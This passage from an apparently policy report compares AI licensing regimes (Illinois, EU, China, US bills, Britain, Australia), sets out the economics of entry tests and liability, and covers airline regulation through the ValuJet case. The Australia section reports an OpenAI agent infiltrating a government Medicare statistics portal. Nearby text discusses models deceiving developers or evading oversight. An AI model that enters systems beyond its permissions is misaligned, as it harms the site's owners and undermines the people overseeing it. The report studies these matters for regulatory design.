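Illinois copied the filing requirement almost word for word, with yearly renewal and the same penalty of $1,000 a day. Both states divide the cost of running the system among the large developers.

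### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires audits of large developers starting in 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires anything similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers in those states only have to describe how they use outside assessors.

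The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. Because the developer writes its own framework, an auditor could find full compliance with a weak one. The auditor must also examine the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the authority to make the framework work. Of the state laws, this one comes closest to the management part of an entry test, but the audit is annual and starts after the company has grown large.

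Illinois sets conditions for auditors, but no official checks beforehand that an auditor meets them. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on site. These restrictions protect trade secrets but could slow the audit considerably. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and AI safety specialists have seldom carried out formal audits.

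An audit that finds serious problems does not in itself lead to a penalty. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and the Attorney General could use the findings as evidence that the developer had broken its own framework. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union and China

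The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American states' figure. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a very large training run knows roughly how much computing it will use, so the notice may fall due before training ends. The Act has no revenue threshold, so the start-up with $5 billion and no revenue would have to notify the Commission, although it would not have to use New York's portal.

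A provider does not need the Commission's permission after giving notice. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the only consequence is that the provider must meet the heavier duties, which are to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's strongest power comes later, when it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

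In China, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices handle the filings. Officials examine the service before launch and can withhold the filing, so in practice this is product approval rather than registration. The assessment covers in detail the training data and the model's answers to forbidden questions. After launch, the provider must remove illegal content, label generated content and deal with complaints.

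The Chinese rules are weak evidence for how a frontier licence would work. They cover a modest chatbot if the public can use it, but not a very powerful model that a company keeps for research or its own use. They mainly regulate what the system says, so a company with careless security could pass if its chatbot gave acceptable answers. The rules do show that a government can review AI services one at a time before launch without halting its industry, since Chinese companies such as Moonshot were competing with the leading American developers by July 2026.

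### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, the main federal bill in the House of Representatives, would have the government license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI developers, but not the developers themselves. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties.

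The bill has three tiers: frontier developers, large frontier developers and very large frontier developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. Whether a developer counts as large or very large depends on how much it and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the past 36 months. BillTrack50's summary also mentions revenue for the top tier. Spending identifies new companies earlier than revenue does, because a start-up spends money on training long before it has customers, though both measures are based on past activity.

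Under the FRONTIER Act, only the very large developers would have to undergo continuing assessment by a licensed body. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the assessor would judge whether a developer's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. This is a broader task than Illinois gives its auditors, because the assessor could find a framework too weak even if the developer had fully complied with it.

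King regards this as the bill's strength, because Congress would not have to write technical standards into a statute that would soon be out of date. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, makes a similar case. It expects competing assessors to improve their methods, and it welcomes the government's power to revoke the licence of one whose work "does not hold up in the field". Judging assessors by how their work holds up in the field might work well for ordinary accidents, but the proof that an assessor was too lenient about catastrophic risks could be a catastrophe. To find out sooner, the government would have to judge assessors on smaller failures and near misses, which it would depend on developers to report.

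The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. A licensing authority could do that by attaching a condition to the developer's licence.

The sponsors defend the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, includes a statement that smaller innovators could keep building technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

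The Act would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers over risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the pieces of a wider AI package could reach a floor vote in December. Congress had reached no consensus by early December, so that timetable looked optimistic.

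### Two Senate bills without an approval stage

In 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal called for licences for advanced models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is less strict. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would prohibit developers from deploying a model without taking part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for doing so, but it sets no standard that models must meet in the evaluation. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing.

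Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would hand over the weights and all the files and software needed to run the model. The NSA would test the model and share guidance. The developer could then release it without approval and without fixing any problems the tests had found. King & Spalding calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

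Warner's bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition covers small but capable models that compute thresholds miss. It is difficult for newcomers, though, because a company may not know what its model can do until it has trained it. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design the capability tests and revise them periodically, and NIST would keep a public register of covered models.

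After a warning and seven days to comply, failure to give the NSA access would carry a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained on sale. That minimum is a hundred times New York's daily penalty for an unfiled statement. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished after 21 days, or who settles a dispute over the results. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the Congress.

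### The export controls of June 2026

American officials have blocked a frontier developer only once, and they used export controls rather than any of these laws. The controls stopped access to Anthropic's models for about eighteen days. Critics called this de facto licensing, and they were right about its effect, since the company could not trade in the affected models until an official allowed it.

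Anthropic had no published test to meet, so it negotiated with the government. Its promises are in effect operating conditions, and the government obtained them by using a power to block that no legislature had created for that purpose. The conditions may well be sensible, but no other developer could tell from them whether the same promises would be enough for its own models, or whether it needed to make them at all.

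Large companies can manage this kind of bargaining because their executives can get a meeting at the White House. A new developer with one model and a few months' cash might not survive eighteen days of it. But the episode was short and involved only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it gives little idea of how officials would run such a system for years.

The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Secretary of the same department, who could use it only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. If that test had applied in June, Anthropic could at least have argued that its models posed no such risk, and a court could have ruled on that argument.

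### Britain's clause on critical suppliers

Britain's government is instead seeking powers over AI developers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for which it tabled a new clause in October 2026. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would cover developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company or a data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then have the developer inspected and its systems tested, require it to run its own tests, and impose sanctions if it refused.

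On her account, the clause contains no entry test. A developer could sell to British customers without first getting permission, and the powers would apply once a sufficiently important customer depended on it. This ties regulation to the harm a failure would cause, which neither compute nor revenue measures well. It also makes a developer's legal position depend on who its customers are, which the developer of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) may not know.

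Smith opposes the breadth of the powers and how fast ministers were pushing the clause through. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The gap between the two figures is small, and those decisions came before the clause existed, so they don't measure its effect. But they suggest that a developer may respond to a demanding regulator by releasing models there late or not at all, even if the regulator never refuses anyone.

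### Australia and the Medicare portal incident

An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, infiltrated an Australian government health website in 2026. The site included a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November the government released the recommendations of a review into the incident. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate.

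OpenAI would probably have passed any ordinary test of capacity. It had money, skilled engineers and a long record of building frontier models, and it could have submitted a long, competent security plan. It might have failed a test of character, depending on how the official viewed its earlier conduct, but nobody could have predicted this incident from its accounts or its managers' qualifications. Only a rule that applied while the company was operating could have helped.

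The American incident-reporting rules, including New York's 72-hour deadline, would probably not have applied. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that entered a statistics portal and hurt nobody would fall outside the first three definitions. It would meet the fourth only if it had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

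Those laws also require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state a summary every three months. If the agent was operating inside OpenAI, the summary might have covered it. But the summary would have gone confidentially to an American state, perhaps weeks later, and the laws would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

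On the same day as the review, the Australian government announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
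- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

All six are operating conditions, and a new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The first is the most likely to have prevented the incident, because it covers development as well as deployment and so would apply to an agent that had not yet been released. The fourth addresses the government's complaint about disclosure. It is unclear whether either would have applied, because in November the government had not yet defined a frontier AI company, an incident or a serious risk, or set a time limit for "rapidly". The review recommended that the government consider deadlines for reporting cyber incidents involving agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions. Such rules would cover the Medicare case without requiring that anyone be hurt first.

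A licence could have required OpenAI to pass an entry test and to keep meeting its standard. After the incident, an authority could then have asked the company to show that it could still control its agents, and limited what they were allowed to do until it had. Australia's announcement included no such step. It also left open whether directors or senior officers would personally face penalties.

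The review and a parliamentary committee both raised the problem that companies tend to keep quiet about incidents if the regulator can use their reports against them. In a letter of 12 October, the committee recommended extending Australia's "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities may use information that a company volunteers. The review called for the government to explore similar protections, and the government accepted this, though its announcement of the six duties did not mention them. Licensing would make the problem worse, because a developer has a much stronger reason to hide an incident if it might lose its licence than if it might only be fined. A licensing authority could make developers more candid by promising not to use such reports, but it would then have to set aside some of its best evidence about whether they were still fit to operate.

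## Economic theory of screening firms and policing conduct

A regulator that depends on companies to report their own incidents lacks information at two stages. When a company applies for a licence, the regulator cannot tell whether the applicant is careful or careless, a problem economists call hidden type. Once the company is operating, the regulator cannot watch everything it does, and even a careful applicant may later take fewer precautions to save money. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. Entry tests mainly address hidden type and operating conditions mainly address hidden action, but some entry tests also change how a company behaves later.

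An entry test distinguishes careful applicants from careless ones only if the careless find it harder to pass. A check for past fraud can work this way. A written security plan is weaker evidence, because a careless developer can hire the same consultants as a careful one. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, similarly argues that a medical exam cannot screen out doctors who would cheat their patients. Some tests are so easy that they have no effect on entry. The encyclopedia entry *Licensing, Occupational* gives the example of licences for anyone "of good moral character", which almost every applicant can get.

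### Minimum standards and required investment

In the best-known model of hidden type, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), used-car buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer a price that suits a car of average quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that quality can fall this way in any market where sellers know more than buyers. A minimum standard, such as a licence, removes the worst sellers, so buyers offer more and some of the better sellers return. Leland found that a standard would leave people better off in a number of cases, though it would not generally produce the best possible outcome. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, re-examined the model and concluded that a standard may or may not be desirable, so hidden quality alone doesn't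 justify a licence.

Leland also found that a profession allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high. Established members already meet the standard, and they can charge more if fewer newcomers do. This is a reason to keep developers from controlling an industry body like the one Hassabis proposes. California's law gives developers the opposite incentive, to promise little, because each developer's safety framework binds only that developer.

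Jonathan Berk, a finance professor interviewed by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018), objects that markets already adjust to bad sellers. He argues that prices fall when there are charlatans in the market, and that driving them out reduces competition and raises prices. His objection works when customers bear the harm, but not when criminals use a stolen AI model to shut down a hospital, because the people who rely on that hospital never bought anything from the developer and no lower price has compensated them for the risk.

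Certification has the same limit. Under certification, the government announces which firms meet a standard but lets the others trade. Svorny argues that theories about ill-informed customers don't justify choosing licensing over certification, but she lists protecting outsiders among the traditional arguments that have lasted. The case for licensing frontier developers therefore rests mainly on harm to outsiders, which Leland's model doesn't cover.

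An entry test can also reduce hidden action. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats a licence as a requirement to invest in training. Training makes good work easier, so a trained professional has less reason to do a poor job when nobody is watching. The nearest equivalent for AI would be requiring a developer to build a secure facility before it trains a model. Once the facility exists, the daily cost of working securely is lower.

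Shapiro found that such a licence tends to help customers who value quality highly and hurt those who would rather pay less. It may produce a net gain if customers cannot see how much training a professional has had, but if they can, it leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. A further difficulty for AI is that some investments are easy to undo. A developer cannot easily undo the construction of a secure building, but it can dismiss its security staff the week after it gets the licence. An entry test based on staff therefore needs a continuing fitness rule as well.

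### When rules work better than liability

Instead of requiring a licence, a government could make companies pay for any harm they cause. This leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows its own business better than a regulator does. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

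Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into a simple model. A company spends *x* on care, and its chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. An accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises:

*x + p(x) × h*

The company has assets *y*, and there is a probability *q* that anyone sues it after an accident. It therefore chooses its care to minimise:

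*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

The term *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If victims always sue and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are identical and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise, the company takes too little care.

The regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the one that suits a company of average risk, but it makes safer companies spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. Rules work better than liability when companies have few assets compared with the harm they could do, when victims seldom sue, or when the companies are similar.

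Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is often best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if companies have too little to lose in a lawsuit, the threat adds nothing, and the standard must be as strict as it would be without liability.

Two of the four considerations favor rules for frontier AI, since the worst accidents could cost more than a developer owns, and victims might struggle to trace the harm to a particular model. Knowledge counts against rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes AI developers as highly opaque about their testing and safety practices, which leaves a regulator poorly placed to write detailed rules. But Shavell extends his model to allow for a regulator that knows something the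 companies don't. An agency with access to intelligence about foreign hackers, or to incident reports from every developer, might be in that position.

Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that negligence costs less to enforce because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check whether or not anything has gone wrong. With only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, waiting for harm would save little compared with the damage from a catastrophe.

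### A worked example of a judgment-proof firm

A judgment-proof firm is one whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a firm treats an accident as costing only what the firm owns. Its example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

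The figures in this example are invented. A developer has $2 billion to lose, including the value of its business. An accident would cost $50 billion and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. A precaution costing $30 million a year would cut the chance to 0.02 per cent.

The expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. The precaution reduces it from $50 million a year to $10 million. This saves society $40 million a year and costs $30 million, so the precaution is worth taking.

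The developer can lose at most $2 billion, and its own expected loss is $2 million a year without the precaution and $400,000 with it. The precaution saves it $1.6 million a year, so a developer that cares only about profit won't spend $30 million on it.

One remedy is an asset test, which lets a firm enter only if it has enough to lose. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident by 0.08 percentage points, so the firm needs assets *A* large enough that:

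*0.0008 × A = $30 million*

This gives $37.5 billion, almost 19 times what the developer has. An operating condition that requires the precaution achieves the same result for $30 million a year. A start-up with good investors might be able to afford that, but very few could put $37.5 billion at stake.

The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. Our developer would then save its whole expected loss by taking the precaution, and the necessary assets would fall to $30 billion. Shavell found that, in general, a firm with too little to pay for an accident is more likely to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability. But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to know what proper care is. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts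 judge this by reasonable practice rather than common practice, which could give published AI safety standards some legal force.

Asset tests also keep out firms that ought to be in business. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but accidents are so rare that its expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who would gladly pay $100,000 to cover the risk they create. Shavell later proved, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), that the best asset minimum is always lower than the full harm. A firm with assets just below the full harm already behaves almost perfectly, so excluding it would sacrifice its useful work for almost no benefit.

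The operating condition can leave too many firms in the business. Suppose the developer's work is worth $35 million a year before it pays for the precaution. The condition makes the developer spend $30 million on the precaution, and it still faces an expected loss of $400,000, so it makes a profit. But society bears the cost of the precaution plus $10 million in expected harm, a total of $40 million, and would be better off if the firm had never started. Shavell criticizes safety rules in general on this ground, because a firm that follows them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

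### Conditions that a regulator cannot check

The condition works in the example because somebody can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Suppose instead that the condition required staff to investigate properly every sign that a model is disobeying instructions. An inspector could count the closed cases but might not be able to tell a real investigation from a token one.

If the inspector would catch a breach one year in ten, a fine of $284 million would be enough. Skipping the precaution would then expose the developer to an expected fine of $28.4 million a year, which comes to $30 million when added to the $1.6 million in expected liability that the precaution saves. If the inspector would catch a breach only one year in a hundred, the fine would have to be $2.84 billion. That is more than the $2 billion the developer has, so the developer would be judgment-proof against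 the regulator as well as its victims. Revoking the licence would not help, because the $2 billion already includes the value of the business.

The asset test now looks better, because a firm with more than $37.5 billion to lose takes the precaution even if no one monitors it. Shavell also mentions criminal penalties. A manager may fear prison even when the company has nothing left to lose, but these penalties are expensive for society to impose.

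The law could also require the developer to insure the $48 billion of harm that it could not pay for itself. Suppose insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. If an insurer can check whether the developer takes the precaution, it charges $48 million a year without it and $9.6 million with it. The precaution then saves the developer $38.4 million in premiums and $1.6 million in expected losses from its own assets. The total of $40 million equals the saving to society, so the developer takes the precaution.

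| Rule (invented figures) | What the firm needs | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nothing in advance | No, it would save only $1.6 million |
| Asset test | $37.5 billion in assets | Yes, just |
| Operating condition that an inspector can check | $30 million a year | Yes |
| Operating condition, with breaches caught one year in 100 | $30 million a year, if it obeys | No, even if the fine is everything it owns |
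| Insurance, if the insurer can check | $39.6 million a year, including the precaution | Yes |
| Insurance, if the insurer cannot check | $48 million a year | No |

An insurer that cannot check whether the developer has taken the precaution has to assume it hasn't, and charge $48 million either way. Insurance can even reduce care. An uninsured developer would pay for a $1 million precaution that saved it $1.6 million, but a developer insured for the full $50 billion would have no financial reason to. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance works better than an asset test when insurers can observe care, but may work worse when they cannot.

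Compulsory insurance also lets in more firms than an asset test. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 100, whatever precautions people take. Some people gain 15 from it and others only 5, so only those who gain 15 should take part. An asset minimum of 50 would deter those who gain 5, but it would also shut out everyone with less than 50. Compulsory insurance at a price of 10 deters the same people and admits anyone who has 10. Shavell adds that firms can often borrow against future profits to pay the premium, so a worthwhile firm is less likely to be excluded for lack of cash.

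All this depends on insurers' willingness to sell enough cover. If they would sell our developer only $8 billion, it and its insurer would have about $10 billion at stake between them, and the precaution would save them $8 million, still far less than it costs. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the industry could pay and American law caps liability at the maximum insurance available. Insurance could therefore support an operating condition but not replace it for the largest accidents.

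### What counts as a barrier to entry

Even a condition that prevents accidents cheaply may keep new firms out. Economists disagree about whether to call such a condition a barrier to entry. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), counted anything that lets established firms keep their prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), counted only costs that newcomers must bear and established firms do not.

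Suppose every developer must take the $30 million precaution. An established company with 10 million customers pays $3 per customer, while a newcomer with 100,000 customers pays $300. The established company can charge well above its own costs before the newcomer can compete with it, so the condition is a barrier in Bain's sense. It isn't one in Stigler's sense, because both companies pay $30 million, and the newcomer would also pay $3 per customer if it grew to the same size.

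*Economics of Occupational Licensing* observes that a hygiene standard can discourage entry much as a licence does, for example by requiring a restaurant to buy special dishwashing equipment. The effect is smaller when the cost of complying rises with the size of the business. Checking users' requests for signs of misuse, for example, costs a large developer more than a small one.

Stigler's definition is useful for finding rules that treat newcomers worse than existing firms. According to Svorny, governments commonly exempt existing firms when they tighten entry requirements, so only newcomers must meet the stricter test. This exemption creates a barrier under either definition. But Stigler's definition is less useful for predicting whether new firms will enter, because a start-up that can't afford to comply stays out even if its rivals paid the same amount. Bain's definition is better for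 that purpose, though a barrier in his sense may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm.

A legislature can reduce the barrier by exempting small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold. But this conflicts with the judgment-proof argument. A developer with $200 million would save $160,000 a year by taking the precaution in the example, so it has even less reason to take it than the developer with $2 billion. Exempting small firms makes sense if their accidents would be smaller too, but much less sense if a company with few assets can train a model as dangerous as those of the largest companies.

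### Why established firms may welcome costly rules

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose the precaution costs the established developer $3 per customer and a smaller competitor $30. If the smaller company raises its prices or closes, the established developer may be able to charge $5 more. It then gains $2 per customer, or $20 million a year if it keeps all 10 million customers.

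A company could support a rule for this reason even if the rule were good, so Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency is poor evidence either way. The details of a company's proposal are more informative. Anthropic's 2026 framework would apply only to developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. That limit is hard to explain as an attempt to burden start-ups, although the framework might still burden a medium-sized rival more than the largest companies.

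In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit, an idea now known as regulatory capture. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little rarely do. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new firms.

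Capture can affect both parts of a licence, because established firms would want a strict entry test, which falls on newcomers, and lenient enforcement of operating conditions, which falls on themselves. Econlib, an economics reference site, describes this pattern in the professions, where licensing agencies usually pursue unlicensed workers more eagerly than they discipline licensed ones. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that licensing American occupations destroys an average of 12 per cent of the value they create, at least among those that some states license and others do not.

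Legislators sometimes leave bad rules in place because they are busy, cannot agree on a replacement, or fear blame for the next accident. *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) therefore goes too far in taking from Stigler the stronger claim that if a regulation's bad effects are obvious and nobody corrects them, somebody must have intended them.

### What the models assume

The worked example depends on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows for frontier AI. If the chance were 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the precaution still removed four-fifths of it, society would save only $4 million a year, $26 million less than the condition would cost. If the chance were 1 per cent, society would save $400 million a year. Officials would have to decide whether to impose the condition without knowing which of these probabilities was closest to the truth.

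The gap between the developer's interest and society's doesn't depend on how likely an accident is. A developer with $2 billion in assets bears 4 per cent of a $50 billion loss, so it gets 4 per cent of the benefit of preventing one. The judgment-proof argument is therefore a sound reason to distrust liability alone for very large accidents, but a regulator cannot use it to decide which precautions to require.

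The example also measures everything in money, which makes little sense for an accident that would leave few survivors to compensate. It treats the developer's earnings as the whole value of its work, although a new medicine or a useful free model may benefit many people who never pay for it. Counting those benefits would strengthen the case for letting more firms in. The example also assumes fixed assets, but a real company can raise more capital or put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

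Shavell assumes that a regulator tries to minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions, while Stigler assumes that it serves the industry. No calculation can show which assumption is closer to how an AI licensing agency would behave. The best available evidence is how regulators in other industries have used their powers to refuse licences and to punish licensed firms.

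## Airlines and nuclear operators

American regulators have used their powers both to block a new airline and to ground an existing one. In 1994 the Department of Transportation refused to let a new airline, ATX, start flying because of one executive's record at other carriers. In 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the same department, grounded ValuJet after one of its planes crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet had passed the department's entry test less than three years earlier.

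Regulators of airlines and nuclear power stations separately judge the company, the machine and how the company runs it. Their experience shows how far regulators can separate an entry test from operating conditions.

### The two permissions an airline needs

An American airline needs "economic" authority from the Office of the Secretary of Transportation and "safety" authority from the FAA. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Information Packet on How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012) explains that economic authority depends on whether the company is "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service. Officials judge this by the company's managers, finances and record of obeying the law.

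The managers need enough business and aviation experience for the kind of airline they propose. Each senior manager submits a CV that accounts for any period of unemployment, and anyone working part-time has to say what else they do. The department also asks who will supervise any maintenance or training the airline contracts out.

To pass the financial test, an airline must have enough money to cover all its startup costs plus three months of normal operation. The department estimates the three-month cost as a quarter of the first year's expected expenses, and counts no revenue. An airline that expects to spend $10 million before its first flight and $80 million in its first year therefore needs $10 million plus $20 million, or $30 million, regardless of expected ticket sales. A bank or another outsider must confirm that the money is available.

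A small carrier called ADI argued with the department over this rule. ADI needed $1.325 million and wanted to count a $1.2 million revenue guarantee, most of it from a federal grant, which would have left $125,000 to find. According to Business Journal Daily's *Regulators Not Sure ADI Meets Financial Fitness Test*, the department would count only the $420,000 from local sources. The department tentatively found ADI fit because a new owner was supporting the company.

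This test has a different purpose from the asset tests in Shavell's models. Having enough money to cover three months' costs makes a new airline less likely to run short of cash and skimp on maintenance, but that money would not compensate the victims of a crash. The department deals with compensation separately, by requiring proof of insurance before the first flight.

For the compliance test, applicants report pending enforcement actions, recent accidents, and any charges of fraud, felony or antitrust violations from the past ten years. The department warns that hiding a problem usually harms an applicant more than the problem itself. American citizens must also control the airline and hold at least 75 per cent of the votes, which would exclude even a very well-run foreign company. Domestic applicants only have to be fit, but an airline that wants to fly abroad must also meet a standard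 of "public convenience and necessity", which is the language of a need test.

The FAA authorises an airline through a certificate and operations specifications, which state what kinds of flying the airline may do and on what terms. The FAA's *Completing the Pre-Application Checklist* tells applicants to design their safety-critical processes and write their system documentation before they apply formally. Older FAA guidance describes checks before certification, which amount to an entry test, along with further checks when an airline's circumstances change and continual checks on how its programmes perform.

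The FAA generally won't review an applicant's manuals until the department reports no significant problems with the economic application. The department's approval takes at least four months and has no effect until the airline also holds the FAA certificate. The two offices divide the work mainly by subject, with the department judging the airline's business and the FAA its flying, and both continue to supervise the airline after it starts operating.

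### When the department looks again

An airline has to remain fit for as long as it holds its authority. The D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, stated that the department must withdraw certification from any airline that no longer meets the standard. In practice the department reviews an airline when something important changes. U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Air Carriers* lists these examples:

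- a change of ownership, which the airline should report 30 days in advance
- a major change in the management team
- a major expansion, such as moving from small aircraft to large ones
- a filing for bankruptcy protection

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FAQ for Fitness Website* also lists a switch from carrying cargo to passengers. An airline that stops flying cannot restart without a new finding of fitness, and after a year it loses its authority unless the department grants a waiver. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) described the same three-part test in an order on a commuter airline, so the basic approach has lasted.

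The department can also grant authority with limits. For most new airlines it sets a maximum number of aircraft, restricts their size or type, or makes the authority expire after a year or so. An airline that wants to go beyond the limits must show that it is fit to. It must also report on its finances, staff and plans after its first year of flying. This kind of restricted licence suits a new company because the department doesn't have to decide at the start whether people who can run three planes could also run fifty.

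### Approval of the aircraft

The FAA approves each type of aircraft separately from the airlines that fly it. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety standards. Airlines can then buy the plane without proving the design again. *Certified Safe* is based on this kind of product approval.

Type approval is only as good as the standard behind it. In October 1993, ValuJet began flying DC-9s, whose cargo holds had no smoke detectors or fire extinguishers. After a 1988 incident on an American Airlines flight, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, had urged the FAA to improve fire protection in such holds. The FAA refused in August 1993. According to the NTSB's *ValuJet592 Accident Report*, the FAA calculated that compliance would cost more than $350 million and decided that the benefits did not justify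 the cost.

### How ValuJet outgrew its entry test

ValuJet started in October 1993 with two aircraft and eight flights a day. By March 1994 it had ten aircraft and 70 daily flights, and by that December it had 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights. It had 52 aircraft when Flight 592 crashed on 11 May 1996.

A senior vice president who joined in June 1994 told NTSB investigators that he had expected a smoothly run company but found maintenance records in poor shape and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". He thought the maintenance department's director of quality assurance could not handle the job. In early 1995 he and the company's president agreed to slow growth, but only to 18 to 21 new planes a year.

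ValuJet used 21 outside companies for maintenance. One of them, SabreTech, which had its own FAA certification, worked on three of ValuJet's planes in Miami in early 1996. Three-quarters of the 587 people who recorded hours on those planes were temporary workers from other firms, and only about a third of the temporary workers held a mechanic's licence. This was not in itself illegal, because the rules required a certificate only for those directly in charge of the work.

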